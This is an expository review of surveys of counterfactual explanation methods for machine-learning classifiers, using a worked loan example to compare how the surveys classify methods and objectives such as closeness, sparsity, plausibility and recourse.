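# Surveys of counterfactual explanation methods and how they classify objectives

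## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what makes one better than another?

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to give a different output. It explains a single decision, and the usual example is a bank's model rejecting a loan application. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and learns, after a refusal, that £45,000 would have been enough.

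They were responding to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people but, on their reading, contains no binding right to an explanation. A modern model may also have millions of interconnected variables, which a layperson could not follow even if the bank disclosed them. A counterfactual avoids this difficulty by describing only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly held that telling a person how far a change in their data would have altered the result could be an appropriate way to meet the GDPR's transparency requirements, and that merely communicating an algorithm was not enough.

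Researchers have since developed dozens of methods for generating counterfactuals and published several surveys of these methods. The methods differ mainly in how they choose among the many possible counterfactuals.

### A loan example

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier f is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". The instance x is the input whose prediction needs explaining. A candidate counterfactual e is an altered version of x that could serve as the explanation. The candidate is valid if f gives it a different prediction from x or, where there are more than two classes, the prediction the person wants.

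Suppose that a bank looks at two features, income and debt, both in thousands. It approves a loan when income minus twice the debt is at least 10. The applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, so the score is 40 − 2 × 20 = 0 and the bank refuses. Here are three candidates:

| Candidate | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 40 − 30 = 10 | approve |
| B | 50 | 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 | approve |
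| C | 46 | 18 | 46 − 36 = 10 | approve |

An income of 45 with the same debt would score only 5, so that candidate is invalid. A, B and C are all valid and land exactly on the threshold, so validity can't be used to choose between them, even though they require different changes from the applicant. A involves paying off debt, B involves a large rise in income, and C involves some of each.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish weak validity, where the new values change the decision for this particular instance, from strong validity, where every input with those values gets a different decision. Candidate B, stated as "an income of 50", is only weakly valid. It works because the applicant's debt stays at 20; someone with the same income and a debt of 25 would score 0. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee strong validity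 if it must also answer every query and mention only values that the instance lacks. Wachter and colleagues' definition requires only weak validity, since it holds all other variables constant.

### Closeness as an optimisation problem

To choose among valid candidates, Wachter and colleagues borrowed an idea from philosophy. On the account that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which S holds. For a classifier, the "worlds" are inputs and similarity becomes a distance, written d. The best counterfactual is then the nearest input with the desired output. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write this as a constrained problem, with y′ for the desired output:

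minimise d(x, e) over all e, subject to f(e) = y′

Wachter and colleagues used a weighted loss, which the software that trains neural networks can minimise directly. Here f(e) is a numerical score:

minimise over e, maximise over λ: λ(f(e) − y′)² + d(x, e)

The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the instance. λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. In practice, they solved for e, raised λ, and solved again until the output was close enough to the target.

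The loan example shows why λ has to rise. Let the target score be 10 and let the distance be the sum of the changes in income and debt. Cutting debt then raises the score most per unit of distance, because debt counts double. If debt falls by t, the loss is λ(10 − 2t)² + t. For λ above 1/40, the loss is smallest at a score 1/(4λ) below 10. With λ = 0.25, the solution is a debt of 15.5 and a score of 9, which the bank would still refuse. With λ = 2.5, the score is 9.9. The solution approaches candidate A as λ grows, but at any fixed λ it is still slightly invalid. A method that uses the weighted form therefore needs a tolerance or a final check.

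The distance matters more than the choice of solver. Wachter and colleagues recommended, as a starting point, adding up the absolute changes in the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a data point's value and the median:

d(x, e) = sum over features k of |x(k) − e(k)| / MAD(k)

Scaling each feature's change by a robust measure of its spread lets features that vary widely in the population change more for the same penalty, and a few extreme data points have little effect on the scale. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged.

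They showed the effect of a poor distance measure using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. For each student, they searched for the changes that would have produced an average predicted grade. With the ordinary squared Euclidean distance, nearly all the change fell on the grade-point average, because its numerical range is much smaller than that of the exam score. For one student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6. When they rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, keeping the model and target the same, that student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

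Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, state the problem more generally. They collect all the inputs that the classifier treats differently from the instance into a search space,

E = { e : f(e) ≠ f(x) }

and define the counterfactual as the member of E that minimises a penalty, pen(e). In the simplest case the penalty is the distance ‖x − e‖. Validity is now a condition for entering the search space, while other requirements either add to the penalty or shrink the space. This form covers most methods, with two qualifications that Laugel and colleagues make themselves. It treats every input on the other side of the decision as equally good, though a classifier's score may separate a narrow approval from a comfortable one. And many methods are search heuristics whose designers never wrote down the function that they minimise.

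### Why there is no single answer

The general form doesn't specify the penalty, and which counterfactual is best depends on the penalty chosen. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000. One valid counterfactual raises only age, to 70. Another raises income to €65,000 and age to 35. The first is better by number of features changed, while the second is better by distance once income and age are on comparable scales.

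Even with a fixed penalty, there may be more than one possible counterfactual. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that several inputs may be equally close. Searches over complicated models can also stop at different local minima depending on where they start. Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points, kept the best result, and suggested that the others could serve as alternatives. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms returned for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and they vary widely.

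This freedom matters because the party that picks the explanation often has an interest in the choice. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This was true, but the model would also have accepted her if she were a man. The lender had said he preferred explanations with few changes, so he should have told her this.

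Researchers have therefore proposed criteria besides validity. Closeness means that the candidate is a small distance from the instance. Sparsity means that the candidate changes few features, which makes the explanation shorter and easier to follow. Plausibility means that the candidate resembles cases that occur in the data or could occur in reality, which excludes a grade-point average of −1.6. Actionability means that the person concerned can make the proposed changes, which excludes becoming ten years younger. Causality means that the candidate is consistent with known causal relations between features. For example, a candidate that adds a degree must also add the years it takes to earn one. Diversity is the degree to which counterfactuals offered together differ from one another.

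Verma and colleagues show how several of these enter the weighted loss. They restrict e to inputs that leave unchangeable features alone, then add a sparsity penalty g and a penalty l for straying from a dataset X:

λ(f(e) − y′)² + d(x, e) + g(e − x) + l(e; X)

Only validity has a test that everyone accepts. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are no clear guidelines on which single measure to use beyond validity.

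### Adversarial examples

The same optimisation problem arises in computer security. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest such alteration "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw differences in practice. Standard attacks make tiny changes to very many variables, such as the pixels of an image, whereas an explanation should change only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they may not represent a possible world, even though they are close to the originals.

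In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift treat counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They see the difference as whether the features mean something to a person, as income does but a single pixel value does not. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues support the mathematical part of this view in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields coincide, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

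Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ even when the same method produces them, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A counterfactual often should be classified correctly. In his thought experiment, a classifier that is never wrong has no adversarial examples but still has counterfactuals, such as the nearest image of a 9 to a given image of a 3. The argument is convincing as a point of definition, and it also applies to the loan example. If the bank's rule were always right about who repays, candidate A would still be a sound explanation but could not be an attack. However, the distinction depends on a true label, which is sometimes disputed or missing.

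He also notes a smaller difference. An attack still works if it changes the original somewhat more than necessary, but an explanation that does so may include an irrelevant change. If a counterfactual changes both income and gender when changing income alone would have been enough, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision.

### Algorithmic recourse

Algorithmic recourse means giving a person the understanding and the actions needed to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. They search for the cheapest action a, from a set A(x) of actions feasible for that person, that changes the decision:

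minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a in A(x)

A counterfactual explanation may not describe a change the person can make. The original method of Wachter and colleagues could propose changing an unchangeable feature even if the person had other ways to change the outcome. For linear classifiers, the method of Ustun and colleagues either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that no feasible action exists.

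*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes contrastive explanations from consequential recommendations. A contrastive explanation describes a profile that would have received the loan, while a consequential recommendation describes the actions that would have produced such a profile. Recommendations require a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, because acting on one feature can change others. Suppose the applicant in the loan example puts a third of any extra income towards debt. Raising income by 6 then also lowers debt by 2, so the applicant reaches candidate C with one action. Following candidate B as advice would have meant raising income by 10.

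Solving the recommendation problem also yields a contrastive explanation, but the reverse does not hold. Karimi and colleagues think recommendations should come first for anyone seeking recourse, but they found that most methods produce contrastive explanations, which need fewer assumptions. Verma and colleagues think the distinction between counterfactuals and recourse has blurred because newer methods take actionability into account. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still bases its account of recourse on that distinction.

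Recourse is also only one purpose a counterfactual can serve. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, contrast it with contestability, which concerns whether a person has grounds to demand that a past decision be reversed. The same counterfactuals can rank in opposite orders for the two purposes. In the law-school experiment, once race could take only its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white. No student could act on that change, but it showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

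## How have the main surveys sorted the methods?

Most surveys of counterfactual explanations sort methods into families and use labels or table columns to record each method's objectives, such as sparsity or plausibility. Laugel and colleagues are unusual in classifying the objectives themselves. The families differ between surveys because the surveyors began with different questions: what kind of model a method can explain, how it searches, how much access to the model it needs, or which theory of explanation it is based on.

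### Which papers the surveys cover

Verma and colleagues' survey has two versions. The first, from 2020, covers 39 papers, and the second, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024, covers more than 350. For the 2020 version, Verma and colleagues started with five papers others had recommended, followed the reference lists, and then searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for "counterfactual explanations", "recourse" and "inverse classification", an older name for finding an input change that alters a prediction. They stopped at 31 July 2020. Of the 39 papers, 29 propose an algorithm and appear in the main table, while the other ten discuss related matters. The counts below come from the 2020 version and describe the field as it stood then.

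Karimi and colleagues tabulate more than 50 technical papers on recourse, dated from March 2014 to November 2020. The earliest entry, SEDC, is three years older than the paper by Wachter and colleagues. SEDC explains a document's classification by finding a set of words whose removal would change it. A 2021 review of evaluation practice counted 52 techniques in the two 2020 surveys and found 48 more, for a total of 100.

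In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chou, Moreira and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews. They searched the databases Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science, then discarded irrelevant results using topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups documents by the words they share. After reading the rest, they kept 125 records from IEEE Xplore, 85 from Scopus and 30 from Web of Science.

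Chou and colleagues followed a formal procedure, but their reported numbers are inconsistent. They report 116 results from Scopus before removing duplicates and 709 afterwards, which can't be right, and they give the number of algorithms they analysed as 26 in one place and 18 in another. Their query also required a word beginning with "caus" or "counterf", so it could miss papers that used only terms such as "recourse" or "inverse classification". They acknowledge that their keywords may have excluded relevant work and that they did not check the references of the papers they found.

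A 2022 survey started from highly cited papers and followed citations backwards and forwards for two steps, because its author judged that varied terminology made a systematic keyword search practically impossible. He then searched Google and Google Scholar with keywords from those papers. He kept published papers, unpublished ones with a fair number of citations, and methods with well-documented software. This approach can find work under unfamiliar names, but it favours papers that were already well known.

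### Sorting by model or by search strategy

*On the Computation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) covers the standard types of model one at a time, including linear and logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees. For each type, it shows how to use the model's mathematics to compute a counterfactual efficiently.

The loan example from the previous section shows why the type of model matters. The bank's rule is linear, with weights w = (1, −2) on income and debt, and the applicant at (40, 20) has to raise the score from 0 to 10. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the nearest approved point lies straight along the direction of the weights, and no search is necessary:

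e = x + (10 − 0) · w / ‖w‖² = (40, 20) + (10/5) · (1, −2) = (42, 16)

The score is now 42 − 32 = 10. The distance is √20, or about 4.5, slightly less than the 5 for candidate A.

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and gives every input in a region the same output. To find a counterfactual, an algorithm can locate the point nearest the original input in each region with the desired output, then keep the closest of these points. This method fails for a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, because a change that flips one tree's output may not change the majority.

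Knowing the model's type helps a bank that wants an exact answer about its own model, but an applicant who sees only the bank's decisions may not know the type.

The 2022 survey sorts methods by how they search, and has four families:

- Optimisation methods write the desired properties into a loss function and pass it to an existing solver. The method of Wachter and colleagues belongs here.
- Heuristic search methods improve a candidate through a series of local choices. Growing Spheres, for example, samples points at random around the instance. It first shrinks the radius until every sampled point gets the same prediction as the instance, and then searches outwards until it finds one that doesn't.
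- Instance-based methods look for real cases in a dataset. The simplest returns the most similar case that received a different prediction.
- Decision-tree methods train a tree to imitate the model and read counterfactuals off the tree. LORE does this with artificial cases that it generates around the instance. A path to a leaf with a different output then gives a list of conditions that would change the decision.

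These families overlap. The survey says that the instance-based and decision-tree families could count as kinds of heuristic search, but it treats them separately to describe them in more detail. Some heuristic methods also use the same loss function as an optimisation method and differ only in how they minimise it.

The 2022 survey uses "decision tree" in a different sense from Artelt and Hammer. LORE can explain any type of model, but the survey puts it in the decision-tree family because it uses a tree as a tool. CEODT, a 2021 method, explains models that are themselves decision trees, but the survey lists it under optimisation because it solves an exact optimisation problem within each leaf. A classification by model type would put CEODT with the trees and LORE with the methods that work on any model.

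Within each family, the survey labels methods by the models and data they can handle, whether they return several counterfactuals, and whether they guarantee validity or can account for actionability and causality. It also separates endogenous methods, which take whole cases or individual feature values from a dataset, from exogenous methods, which can make up new values. It has no column for plausibility, on the grounds that a penalty for unrealistic candidates does not guarantee realistic ones, whereas endogenous methods give plausible results by construction. The second claim is too strong for methods that combine values from different records, because a dataset may contain 19-year-olds and people with doctorates without containing a 19-year-old with a doctorate.

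### Scoring methods on many columns

Verma and colleagues assess every algorithm on the same table columns instead of dividing methods into families, so a reader can look up a method by whichever requirement matters most.

The first columns record how much access to the model each algorithm needs and which types of model it can explain. Some algorithms need the complete internals, such as every node of a tree. Others need gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in each input, and others need only the model's predictions. The next columns cover amortisation, Verma and colleagues' term for learning a general mapping from instances to counterfactuals during training, which lets an algorithm answer new queries quickly. Most algorithms instead solve a new optimisation problem for each person. A related column records whether one run can produce several counterfactuals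 for the same person.

The remaining columns cover the objectives and the treatment of features. They record whether an algorithm encourages sparsity, keeps candidates close to the data, respects causal relations, accounts for which features a person can change, and has a suitable distance measure for categorical features such as occupation.

Researchers had pursued these aims unevenly by mid-2020. Of the 29 algorithms in the table, 11 were designed to stay close to the data, 10 accounted for which features a person could or would change, and three included causal relations. Only one, by Mahajan and colleagues, was amortised, and it was also one of the three causal methods. These counts cover design features and don't measure how well any algorithm achieved its aims.

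Karimi and colleagues use a table too, but they organise it around the stages of solving a recourse problem. The columns under "formulation" describe the problem that a method can pose: the type of model, the limits on what a person can change, the kind of plausibility required, any demand for sparsity or diversity, and the type of data. Plausibility enters at the very start, in their definition of the set of possible explanations:

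{ e in P : f(e) ≠ f(x) }

Here P is the part of the input space that is plausible given the training data. The search space E in the previous section had no such restriction.

The "solution" columns list each method's algorithmic tool and the access it requires. The tools range from gradient descent and genetic algorithms to integer programming, which finds exact solutions to problems with whole-number variables. Karimi and colleagues distinguish more levels of access than Verma and colleagues do. A method may need the model's decisions, class probabilities, gradients or full internals, and some also need a dataset. The "properties" columns record whether a paper analyses three things: whether the method finds the best available solution, whether it finds a solution whenever one exists, and how its running time grows.

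The two tables sometimes classify the same method differently. Verma and colleagues list CEM, an early method for contrastive explanations, as needing gradients, while Karimi and colleagues list it as needing class probabilities. The difference matters to anyone who can see a model's probabilities but not its internals, because they could use CEM only if the second listing is right.

Karimi and colleagues also mark the strength of the evidence for each entry. Their symbols distinguish settings that a paper tested, settings to which its algorithm would extend naturally, and settings that it only partially supports. For example, a method that needs only predictions should work on any model, but its designers may have tried it on only one type. Karimi and colleagues warn readers not to use the table as a ranking.

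### Sorting by theory or by evaluation

*A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* (Stepin et al., 2021) focuses more on what justifies calling an algorithm's output an explanation than on how the algorithm works. It systematically reviews theoretical accounts of explanation, then computational methods, and examines how far the methods rest on the theories. Its taxonomy covers both theories and methods. This makes the survey more useful for comparing definitions than for choosing an algorithm.

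Chou and colleagues focus more narrowly on causation, and they group the algorithms by the theoretical approach each derives from. They argue that an algorithm that can't tell correlation from causation may produce misleading explanations. Their central concept is causability, a term from Holzinger and colleagues for how much causal understanding an explanation gives a human expert in a particular context.

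One survey states that there are six groups of methods but describes seven. Instance-centric methods look for a counterfactual close to the instance, following Lewis and Wachter et al. Constraint-centric methods turn the search into a set of conditions for a logic solver to satisfy, and genetic-centric methods evolve a population of candidates. Regression-centric and game-theory-centric methods adapt LIME and SHAP, two popular techniques for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Case-based methods store good counterfactuals and reuse them for similar instances. Probabilistic-centric methods use models such as random walks or probabilistic graphs.

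Several of these groups are defined more by a search technique than by a theory of explanation. A genetic algorithm, for instance, can minimise the same distance as gradient descent, and choosing one over the other implies nothing about causation. The probabilistic group is the most relevant to Chou and colleagues' question, because some of its graphical models could represent causes in the way the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed. Chou and colleagues conclude that the model-agnostic algorithms of the time, which work with any type of model, were not based on a causal theory and so could not provide causability.

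A later review of causality and explainable AI, in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), covers 51 peer-reviewed publications from December 2017 to August 2022. It points out that "counterfactual" confusingly has two meanings. In Pearl's framework, a counterfactual concerns what would have happened under a different cause, and answering it requires a causal model. In explainable AI, the word applies to any instance with an alternative outcome. Surveys of causal methods and surveys of counterfactual explanations can therefore use the same search term for different concepts.

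The 2021 review of evaluation practice is organised around four ideas that its authors think have driven the field: counterfactuals should be close to the instance, change the right features, stay within the distribution of the data and, possibly, draw on real cases. The review also sets out five gaps in how researchers test these ideas, including a shortage of user studies and direct comparisons between methods. The four ideas are closer to a classification of objectives than the other schemes described here, but a method may follow several of them, so they don't divide the 100 methods into separate groups.

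### Two methods in four schemes

FACE and DiCE, two well-known methods, show how much depends on the scheme.

FACE, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, looks for a counterfactual that the applicant could reach through a series of realistic intermediate steps. It treats the cases in a dataset as points on a map and links those that lie close together. Each link has a cost:

cost of link = length of link × c

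The factor c is low where the data are dense and high where they are sparse. FACE then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the path with the lowest total weight through a network, to reach a case with the desired prediction. The user can also require a minimum density or a minimum classifier confidence.

Suppose the bank's records include people who match candidates A and B, and a refused customer, M, with an income of 45 and a debt of 20. FACE links points that are no more than 5 apart. The applicant is 5 away from A, but the link crosses a sparse region where c is 3, so its weighted length is 15. The route to B goes through M in two links of length 5. If c is 1 along both, the route's weighted length is 10. FACE therefore returns B, even though A is half as far away.

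DiCE, by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, returns several counterfactuals at once. For a set of k candidates e₁ to eₖ, it minimises:

average prediction loss + λ₁ · average distance to x − λ₂ · diversity(e₁, …, eₖ)

The first term penalises candidates that miss the desired prediction. The second uses the MAD-scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, and the third rewards sets whose members differ from one another. If λ₂ were zero, all k candidates could end up at the same point. After the optimisation, DiCE makes the result sparser by restoring features to their original values, from the smallest relative change to the largest, for as long as the candidate remains valid.

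The four schemes place the two methods as follows:

| Scheme | FACE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Search strategy (2022 survey) | Instance-based | Optimisation |
| Verma and colleagues (2020 version) | Needs only predictions; one counterfactual; stays close to the data; no sparsity | Needs gradients; several counterfactuals; sparsity; no mechanism for staying close to the data |
| Karimi and colleagues | Graph and heuristic search; needs only queries | Gradient optimisation; needs gradients |
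| Chou and colleagues | Instance-centric | Instance-centric |

The 2022 survey separates FACE from DiCE because FACE selects an existing case and DiCE constructs new ones. Verma and colleagues' columns show how the methods differ in practice. A consultant without access to the gradients of the bank's model could run FACE, given a dataset, but not the standard form of DiCE. DiCE would better serve an applicant who wanted several options.

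Only Chou and colleagues put DiCE and FACE in the same group, which they call instance-centric. DiCE fits well because it extends the loss function of Wachter and colleagues. FACE fits poorly, because they define the group by random changes to features and a search for the nearest candidate, but describe FACE as finding a path between existing data points. The grouping makes more sense as an answer to their question about causation, since neither method uses a causal model. The term "instance-centric", which refers to the instance that needs explaining, is also easy to confuse with "instance-based", which refers to the stored cases from which a method draws its answer.

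### Specialised surveys

As the literature grew, some surveys took a single problem or type of data and divided it more finely. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) divides methods by the kind of change an explanation should withstand. The bank may retrain its model, several equally accurate models may disagree about the same candidate, the applicant may follow the advice imprecisely, or the applicant's data may be slightly different to begin with. Candidate A is fragile in the third case, because if the applicant reduces the debt to 15.2 instead of 15, the score is 9.6 and the bank still refuses. None of the general schemes above uses robustness as its main division.

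Methods for graphs need different categories because the input is a network, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, and a counterfactual may remove a connection instead of raising a number. CF-GNNExplainer, for example, searches for the smallest set of connections whose deletion changes the prediction. MEG, which works on molecules, allows only changes that leave a chemically valid compound. The 2022 survey left such methods outside its four families. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2024) gives them their own taxonomy, which separates explanations of individual predictions from explanations of a model as a whole.

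For computer vision, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) classifies counterfactuals along three independent dimensions, so a method has a position on each and doesn't have to fit into a single family. The first dimension is use, such as explanation, recourse or checking a model for unfairness. The second is the type of data, and the third is how a method constructs the counterfactual, for instance by altering the raw input or a concept within it. Most of the older schemes don't classify methods by use. Karimi and colleagues come closest to doing so, by distinguishing explanations from recommendations.

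*CEL* (2026) is a software library and benchmark that puts 14 methods through the same tests on 18 datasets. It compares methods by their measured results, whereas the surveys mostly record what each method was designed to do.

### The surveys compared

| Survey | Subject | Coverage | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artelt and Hammer (2019) | Efficient computation | Standard types of model, such as linear models and decision trees | Type of model |
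| Verma and colleagues (2020; enlarged 2024) | Counterfactual explanations in general | 39 papers in 2020, from recommended papers, reference lists and two search engines; more than 350 in 2024 | A common rubric: access, amortisation, properties of the counterfactual, treatment of features |
| Karimi and colleagues (2020) | Algorithmic recourse | More than 50 technical papers, from March 2014 to November 2020 | Formulation, solution and properties |
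| Stepin and colleagues (2021) | Contrastive and counterfactual explanation | Systematic literature review | Theoretical and computational approaches |
| Chou and colleagues (2021) | Counterfactuals and causal understanding | 240 records from three databases; 18 or 26 algorithms | Underlying theoretical approach |
| Review of evaluation practice (2021) | How researchers test the methods | 100 methods, 48 of them missing from the two surveys of 2020 | Four guiding ideas and five gaps in evaluation |
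| Search-strategy survey (2022) | Methods for explaining classifiers | Highly cited papers, two steps of citations and web searches | Optimisation, heuristic search, instance-based, decision tree |
| Jiang and colleagues (2024) | Robustness | Methods for robust counterfactuals | Kind of disturbance |
| Prado-Romero and colleagues (2024) | Graphs | Methods for graph data | Individual predictions or whole models |
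| *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) | Computer vision | Counterfactuals for images, text, tables and mixed data | Use, type of data and construction |

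## What separates criteria that need only the instance from those that use data or user information?

Laugel and colleagues sort criteria by the information that someone needs in order to compute them. Their classification is a small part of a paper about diversity, and it fits in one table. Here x is the instance, X is a set of data points and U is the user who receives the explanation:

| Class | Criteria | Depends on |
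|---|---|---|
| General | Closeness, sparsity | x |
| Data-context | Local density, proximity, path density, justification | x, X |
| User-context | Actionability, causality, personalisation | x, U and optionally X |

Every criterion also takes the candidate e as input, since e is what it assesses. In this table, "proximity" means nearness to observed data points, although many other papers use the word to mean closeness to the instance.

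General criteria apply to any candidate and require only comparing it with the instance. Data-context criteria concern where the candidate lies among real cases or, for path density, how dense the data are along the whole route to it. Laugel and colleagues include them because minimising distance alone can produce unrealistic candidates. User-context criteria cover what the person can change, how changing one feature affects others, and what the person already knows.

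In the loan example, the applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, and candidate C has an income of 46 and a debt of 18. These four numbers are enough to calculate that C changes two features by a total of 8. But checking whether any real customer resembles C requires the bank's records, and finding out whether the applicant could earn 6 more requires asking the applicant.

The table is most useful for ruling methods out. An outside adviser may have neither the bank's records nor knowledge of the applicant's circumstances. An adviser who can only submit test applications to the bank's model can check validity, closeness and sparsity, but not density. Growing Spheres suits this situation, since *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), which introduced it, describes a search that does not rely on existing data. Karimi and colleagues' survey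 also records which methods need a dataset, but the three classes link that need to particular objectives.

Collecting user information can compromise privacy. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that a lender might have to know about an applicant's health, family and study plans to give suitable advice. It calls this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them more control. Some applicants might accept that, as people do when they confide in a lawyer, but lenders don't share a lawyer's duty to act in the client's interest.

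### Four ways to measure a change

Closeness and sparsity both start from the change in each feature, δ(k) = e(k) − x(k). The usual distances combine these changes differently:

- L0 is the number of features for which δ(k) is not zero.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ(1)| + |δ(2)| + …
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, √(δ(1)² + δ(2)² + …).
- L∞ is the largest absolute change in any one feature.

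Strictly speaking, L0 is a count and not a distance, because it ignores the size of each change. It is the usual measure of sparsity, while L1 and L2 are the usual measures of closeness. The next table applies all four to the loan candidates and to the nearest approved point in Euclidean distance from the previous section, here called D:

| Candidate | Income | Debt | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
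| A | 40 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 46 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 6 |
| D | 42 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

Of the four, A is the best by L1 and D is the best by L2. If income rises by a and debt falls by b, the applicant's score rises by a + 2b, which has to equal 10. Under L1, every unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, however much the feature has already changed. Reducing debt by one unit raises the score by 2, while increasing income by one unit raises it by only 1, so the L1 distance is smallest when only debt changes, which gives A.

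Under L2, each further unit of change in a feature adds more to the squared distance than the last. After debt has fallen by some amount, raising income as well therefore gives a smaller distance than lowering debt alone. The minimum is at a = 2 and b = 4. L∞ counts only the largest change, so the best solution moves both features by the same amount, 3⅓. Chou and colleagues give the same reason for L∞'s less sparse solutions.

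L0 is the same for A, B, and even a candidate with an income of 500 and the same debt, since each changes one feature. Methods therefore rarely use it alone.

L1 favours sparse solutions but doesn't guarantee them. If the applicant could reduce the debt by only 3, income would also have to rise by 4, so the best L1 solution would change both features. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), the paper that introduced DiCE, treats sparsity as a separate requirement even though its distance measure already uses L1.

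Wachter and colleagues compared two distances in their law-school experiment. For the student with a grade-point average of 3.7, the counterfactual found with the rescaled Euclidean distance changed both the average and the exam score. The one found with the MAD-scaled L1 distance changed only the exam score, from 48 to 32.4. With this distance, the grade-point average stayed the same for all five students in their table. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of L1, because the scaling changed too.

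*GeCo* (2021), which describes a fast search method, provides a cleaner test. With L1 alone, the method sometimes changed more features than necessary. With L0 and L1 weighted equally, it always changed exactly one feature on two standard datasets, one on credit and one on income. That single change could be larger than several smaller ones would have been, so the paper recommends including L0 only when the aim is to limit the number of changes. Adding L∞ made no significant difference, possibly because L1 already limits the largest change.

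Karimi and colleagues describe a general formula that lets the designer mix all four:

distance = α · L0 + β · L1 + γ · L2 + ζ · L∞

An alternative is to set a hard limit on sparsity, such as at most one changed feature, and then minimise some other distance. In the loan example, this limit rules out C and D, leaving A and B, and A has the smaller L1 distance. Karimi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether sparser explanations are better.

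Growing Spheres first finds a nearby candidate by L2 distance, then tries to reduce the number of features that differ. On the loan example, the first step would end close to D. Restoring D's income to 40 gives a score of 8, and restoring its debt to 20 gives a score of 2, so the bank would refuse either version. The second step would therefore remove neither change, and the applicant would get a two-feature explanation even though A changes only one feature and is only slightly further away.

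For some types of data, closeness and sparsity are the same criterion. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) deals with sequences of activities, such as the steps in a rental application. It measures closeness by the proportion of positions at which two sequences differ and sparsity by the number of such positions. For a given instance, the closeness measure is the sparsity measure divided by the length of the sequence, so both rank candidates in the same order.

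### Does closeness depend only on the instance?

In Laugel and colleagues' table, closeness depends only on x, but the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended also needs a dataset to supply each feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose that the MAD among the bank's customers is 10 for income and 2 for debt:

| Candidate | L1 | L1 divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
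| B | 10 | 10/10 = 1 |
| C | 8 | 6/10 + 2/2 = 1.6 |

The order is now reversed, with B moving from furthest of the three candidates to closest, because incomes vary so much among these customers that a rise of 10 is small by comparison. In general, A is closer than B only when the MAD of debt is more than half the MAD of income. At another bank with the same approval rule but a MAD of 10 for both features, A would score 0.5 and B would score 1, so the same applicant would get a different explanation.

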